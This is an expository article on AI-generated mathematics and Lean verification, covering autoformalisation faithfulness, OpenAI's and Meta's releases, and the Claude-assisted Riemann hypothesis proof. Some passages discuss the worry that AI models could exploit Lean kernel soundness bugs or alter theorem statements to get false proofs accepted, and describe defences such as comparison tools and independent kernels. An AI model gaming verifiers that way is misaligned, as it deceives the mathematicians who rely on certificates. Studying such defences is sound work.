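*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* also contains an impossibility result. It concerns texts that define something that may not exist. Suppose an author takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to xₖ. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if n exists.

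For p = x₁ + x₂ − n, there is no smallest n without a solution, because every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0. A translation into Lean can hide this, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean confirms the equation even though the number described in the text doesn't exist.

To avoid this mistake every time, a translator would have to determine, for any polynomial, whether n exists. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this when k is at least 9, even if it can consult an "oracle" for the halting problem, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program will eventually stop. The polynomials for which n exists form a Σ⁰₂-complete set, and more elaborate definitions lead to problems at every higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. When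 the researchers write that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem", they mean harder than any problem at a finite level of this hierarchy.

The proof makes very strong assumptions about the translator. The translator must handle every polynomial on an infinite list and always return either a faithful translation or a report that the text can't be translated. It must also reject any text that defines something that doesn't exist.

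A translator that may leave cases undecided can avoid this problem by requiring a proof that n exists before using n. It would never mistranslate a definition of this kind, but it would fail to translate some texts that do make sense. Real papers also define particular objects and usually explain why those objects exist. Similarly, people routinely prove that particular programs halt, even though no program can decide this for every program. The theorem rules out a translator that settles every case, but it doesn't predict how often a good translator will fail on ordinary papers. It also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches, which came from a search that never tested for faithfulness.

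A failed project at Meta is better evidence about current practice. In spring 2026 the company announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Bastounis and colleagues quote comments on individual books that several Lean users made in an online discussion. One user looked at a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and could not find any that were accurate. Another found that the system had proved only those parts of an algebraic geometry book that were already in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Meta had mostly relied on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful, and those checks evidently missed many errors.

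### The release of 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, written by an internal model. OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and would add others as it obtained them. According to the repository's introduction, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), some of the results without Lean code "could have issues".

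OpenAI withdrew three papers on 7 October because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. A reader can easily miss a sign error, but Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty step.

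Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, add that 14 other papers needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level. They also report that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. If most attempts failed, the base rate of sound proofs was low, which made a dependable check especially valuable. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate, since few people can have studied most of the papers closely.

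Published counts of the papers with Lean code differ widely. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a November post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, reports that about 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but it also refers to 290 theorems with code, which would be 40% of 722.

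The figures probably differ partly because people counted different things. Fortnow's list marks Lean code by group of related papers, not by individual paper. The French article may have reported a count of problems as a count of manuscripts, since 162 is 44% of the 372 problems. The sources also differ on whether incomplete code qualifies, and the repository may have grown between October and November.

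A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Buzzard estimates in his post that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, and Buzzard suspects that it published the collection while some formalisations were unfinished.

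Leech and colleagues wrote in October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, according to the Xena post, nobody had systematically tested many of the papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

Other mathematicians want more than a matching statement. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman accepts results that Lean has verified but regards doing so as basically an appeal to authority. Friedman argues that mathematicians come to know a result by trying and failing to refute it, and that a certificate is an "unsatisfying substitute" for that. On this view, people would still have to work to understand the proof even if the translation were perfectly faithful. Bastounis and colleagues also value understanding, but their immediate worry is that people will study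 a wrong argument because Lean accepted a different one.

### How quickly the difficulty changed

A year earlier, models could rarely write a proof in advanced mathematics that Lean accepted. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, November 2025) introduced two sets of 100 algebra problems with statements already written in Lean. FATE-H is at the level of honours and graduate courses, and FATE-X at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. A model passed a problem if at least one of its 64 attempts produced a valid proof.

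| Solver | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 3% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 3% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 0% |
| Doctoral students and postdocs, in prose | 73% | 21% |

The people had an easier task in that they didn't have to write Lean, which was the main obstacle for the models. Experts read the prose reasoning that four of the models wrote before their code and found it correct much more often than the code. The most common faults in the code were invented references to Mathlib and a poor command of Lean. FATE-X was especially hard to formalise because 38% of its problems needed definitions that Mathlib didn't have.

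Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that five leading journals had accepted papers with proofs by AxiomProver by May 2026. The system translates a problem from prose into Lean and then proves it. Around the start of September, Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, which, according to Computational Complexity, "hardly caused a stir". These projects show that getting Lean to accept an advanced proof is less of an obstacle than it was, though they aren't directly comparable with FATE, where models had 64 attempts and a limit on length.

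Checking for faithfulness has become harder as a result. When the models in FATE failed, Lean rejected their code, so the failure was obvious. A system whose code Lean nearly always accepts can fail without any warning, so someone has to work out what the code proves.

### Testing whether a translation is faithful

Checking the translation usually starts with the theorem's statement, which a person can read without following the proof. Buzzard's post uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A translator might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but that statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

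This mistake would show up as soon as someone tried to prove the statement in Lean, because no proof exists. A mistake that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the translation required a, b and c all to be odd. The sum of two odd numbers is even, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

How hard a statement is to check depends on the definitions behind it. Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging in the statement of one result in OpenAI's release, about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, because it is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function. The AI company Axiom recently formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement, by contrast, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard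 has not met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully.

Buzzard thinks the existence of the proof is by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. If the definition of one group were wrong, the list would probably lack a real group, and the theorem would be false. But an extra entry on the list would leave the theorem true, so a proof wouldn't reveal that error.

Once people have approved a statement, they also have to make sure that the AI system doesn't change it while looking for a proof. gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, recommends keeping the theorem statements in a directory of their own and using two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to check the finished proofs against them. For FATE, five specialists wrote the statements and two reviewers each spent more than 20 hours checking them. A program then matched the text of each model's theorem and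 definitions against the originals. (A Lean file needs further checks too, for instance on the assumptions its proof uses.)

Even a correct statement may not be the one people care about, and Lean can't settle which theorem should count. Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole".

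All these tests concern the statement. To check the written argument, someone has to match each lemma in the paper with a theorem in the code and compare their assumptions and conclusions, as Bastounis and colleagues did for two estimates. A model can speed this up by pointing out possible mismatches for an expert to confirm. If the model finds none, that is much weaker evidence that the code matches the paper, because the models that checked Meta's textbooks missed many bad translations.

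Another idea is to have an AI system translate the finished Lean proof back into prose and compare it with the paper. The round-trip test on Texas laws, described earlier, worked on the same principle. Bastounis and colleagues object that the new text might misrepresent the Lean proof, and that someone would still have to decide whether its reasoning matches the original. But if the new text is faithful to the Lean proof, it is useful even when its argument differs from the paper's, because it explains the proof that Lean checked. The authors could publish it in place of their original argument.

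Researchers can also test a translator with deliberate errors, as Cornish and colleagues did with single steps. In the Navier–Stokes paper, for example, changing the four extra derivatives to three would make the sum in the written proof infinite, and the argument would fail. A faithful translator should then report that it can't complete the step. If it returned the five-derivative theorem anyway, it would not be translating the altered text.

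## The Riemann hypothesis proof that exists only in Lean

Readers of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof had to ask whether its Lean code matched the paper, but the next famous proof had no paper. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, introduced by a four-page note. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers who unpacked the files counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no comments.

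Alpöge wrote in the note that a written version ran to over 250,000 pages. Landymore's (2026) *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he called that figure a "joke" three days later. The real length was about 60,000 pages, which is still far more than any referee could read.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each whole number x above 1 has an independent chance of 1/ln x of being prime. That would give about 78,627 primes up to a million, while the actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the gap between the two figures never grows much faster than the square root of the range, which for a million is 1,000. It is usually stated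 in terms of the zeta function, whose zeros determine the size of the gap. Under the hypothesis, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

Alpöge's argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement about curves using polynomials that vanish to high multiplicity, as x³ does at 0. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity. In passages of the note quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he led Claude towards combining two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Claude therefore had an expert's direction but no expert demonstration to follow, because no proof existed.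 Alpöge admits that he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### What the kernel checks

In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Lean's kernel accepts an application of this function only if the input has type A. The kernel checks every inference, down to the axioms, using a short list of rules like this one, and the check doesn't depend on how Claude found the proof.

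The proof's length doesn't make the kernel's check less reliable either. Human referees and model judges become less reliable as proofs get longer, but for the kernel a longer proof mainly takes more computing time. The check is just as reliable for an argument unlike anything published before, because the kernel follows fixed rules and doesn't learn from examples. However, any bug in the kernel will cause the same mistake every time a proof triggers it.

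### Buzzard's four questions

In a post on Xena eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. The table gives the answers from *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement that the Lean and Mathlib communities issued the day after the release.

| Question | What could be wrong | Answer for this proof |
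|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended one? | The code proves a different theorem | It is Mathlib's own statement, which experts had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Lean can't process the files | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does it prove that statement? | The code has changed a definition | Two comparison tools found an exact match |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | The kernel accepts an invalid proof | Several independent checkers also accepted it |

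Only the first question needs human judgement about mathematics. Lean can't settle that question, because it accepts any well-formed statement, even Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which doesn't exclude 0.

For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already had this definition:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

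The condition on n excludes the trivial zeros. It works only if the natural numbers include 0, since n = 0 gives −2. If they started at 1, the definition would exclude only −4, −6 and so on, and −2 would be a counterexample.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where the zeta function has no value. A function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's zeta function is about −0.977 at 1. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), by David Loeffler and Michael Stoll, describes the project that produced this definition. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first version of the formal statement left out s ≠ 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. The omission was harmless because the value at 1 isn't 0. If it had been, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal statement would have been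 false.

There is also some indirect evidence that the definition is right. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. For every whole number n above 5,040, it states that

the sum of the divisors of n < e^γ × n × ln ln n,

where e^γ is about 1.781. Anyone can read this without knowing what a zeta function is. A mistake in Mathlib's definition of zeta would probably have blocked the derivation.

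### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge also announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, specifies that the name here covers only Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and describe how primes are distributed among, for instance, the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. Mathematicians often use the name for much broader families of L-functions.

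The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also cover four other theorems in the code, three of them about Dirichlet L-functions, and the machine evidence for these is just as good. But Mathlib had no formal statements of these theorems, so the statements came with the release, and fewer experts have vetted them.

Artificial Wasteland went through these statements clause by clause and found that small details matter. One statement covers zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. It would be false if it also allowed a real part of 0, because the simplest Dirichlet L-function for odd numbers is ζ(s) × (1 − 2⁻ˢ), and the second factor is zero at s = 2πi/ln 2, which has a real part of 0.

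### Compiling and comparing

Compiling so much code takes a powerful computer. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. He had put the code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the machine, because AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled the Riemann proof on the day of its release. Lean can export a compiled proof as a plain list of definitions and inferences, and this one takes up about 62 gigabytes. Everyone who reported compiling the code got the same export. The later checks used this file, so any malicious commands in the original code could not interfere with them.

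A proof that compiles can still prove the wrong theorem, because a programmer can give a familiar name to a new definition. To check for this, volunteers wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem without proving it. Two programs, Comparator and con-leche, confirmed that this statement was identical to the one in Alpöge's code. Sutherland also checked that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, since the code could otherwise have assumed the Riemann hypothesis as a fourth.

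### Bugs in Lean

A soundness bug is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a false statement. One such bug is enough to make a checker unreliable, because a proof of 0 = 1 can be extended in a line or two to a proof of any theorem. In August 2026 Leo de Moura, who developed Lean, published a post-mortem on a soundness bug in its kernel. In his post, Buzzard mentions that some people concluded that Lean could well have more such bugs, that AI systems will exploit them, and that a Lean certificate therefore means little. He considers that too pessimistic.

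Another bug followed in September. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used it to get Lean to mark a tiny fake proof as checked. The bug affects every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. So that version's acceptance of the proof would not have been enough to settle the fourth question.

Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, writes that people had found very few soundness bugs before 2026, but AI models then became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner has never seen a model do this without being told to, only publicity stunts staged to look that way.

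The usual protection against kernel bugs is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people. Slides published by Lean (2026) list the official kernel in C++, nanoda in Rust and lean4lean in Lean itself, among others. Two programs are unlikely to contain the same mistake, so a false proof that passes one should fail in another. Nanoda accepted the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 files, though five of them first exceeded its default limit on computation. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one of the types it uses. Newer versions accepted it.

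Independent kernels guard against mistakes in the code, but they all implement Lean's logic, so a contradiction in that logic would make them all unreliable. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, finds some reassurance in a 1997 paper by Werner on the kind of logic that Lean uses. Werner showed how to translate one dialect of this logic into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that dialect would therefore also be a contradiction in the extended set theory, which would surprise mathematicians much more than a bug in Lean. Werner's result is about the logic, so it can't rule out mistakes in the software.

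Breitner built con-leche to deal with both risks. It comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false statement, and con-ron comes with such a proof too. Some trust is still needed, because something has to check the proof about con-leche. But a false Riemann proof would have had to get past checkers with different code and different justifications.

The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but according to Maier that check was still running on the morning of 22 November. The kernel had by then accepted every file separately. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all six kernels accepted it the next day, after five hours. The shorter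 proof also uses a later version of Lean, released after the fix for the September bug.

### A 940-page draft in prose

A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted another proposed proof in a *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI. Brian Conrad, his former doctoral supervisor, had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". 大皖新闻's *AI六周，人类十二年* (2026) says that Masullo began the work 12 years earlier and that his claim covers more functions than Alpöge's. Masullo and Conrad knew that the draft had scattered gaps and had hoped to spend another year on it.

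About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems that they had found with the help of different AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). He thinks these need to be resolved before anyone can accept the proof (IANS, 2026).

The reports don't settle whether the proof can be repaired. *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post by a number theorist (Persiflage, 2026), gives little weight to such analyses by themselves, because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. Persiflage is sceptical of the draft for another reason, having heard years ago that Masullo claimed to have proved several other famous conjectures.

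Prose makes this kind of criticism possible. A reader can turn to a doubtful lemma on page 600 and check whether it follows, and a single error that no one can repair invalidates the argument. But if readers find nothing wrong, they learn much less. Conrad read for months and could not certify all 940 pages, and a model that reports no errors may have missed one. Lean's checkers accepted a 17-million-line proof within about a day, but no critic could have found a weak point by reading it.

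### Certainty without understanding

Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he didn't fully understand. Persiflage disagrees, arguing that a proof can now exist without its author understanding it, which wasn't possible in the past, and that throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. In this view, Alpöge found the proof more than he composed it, and everyone can now try to read it.

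Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results announced that day by how "digested" they are, meaning how much of each argument a mathematician could explain to a colleague. The most digested is a proof that the Euler equations for fluids can produce a singularity, which people can read. The second is a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, whose strategy is clear but whose paper still needs proper writing. The Riemann proof is the least digested. All three have Lean versions, so the ranking doesn't reflect how certain they are. Tao expects digestion to take some time, but notes that there is at least a human author to ask.

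Certainty about the Riemann hypothesis is valuable because, according to Maier, thousands of published results assume it. Those results no longer depend on an unproved statement. However, Aaronson points out that AI had recently proved a weaker result, that no non-trivial zero is more than 3/8 away from the expected line, and he thinks this already had most of the same implications for number theory.

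Aaronson also expected the proof to stand, though the community had not finished checking it. Kernel bugs have allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit one, but Aaronson saw no sign of that here. Several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none of them had a Lean certificate. Even so, Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves, which will probably take years.

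The certificate can help with that work, because anyone who simplifies the code can rerun the kernel and immediately check whether the proof still holds. Sernau's compact version has about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. It uses a different version of Mathlib, and some definitions underlying the theorems have changed. Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's warning that nobody has formally checked that the two versions are equivalent.

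Turning the Lean code into prose is slower. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein, working with three AI systems, had a 265-page guide ready two days after the release. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers. It reduces that inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so a reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those steps.
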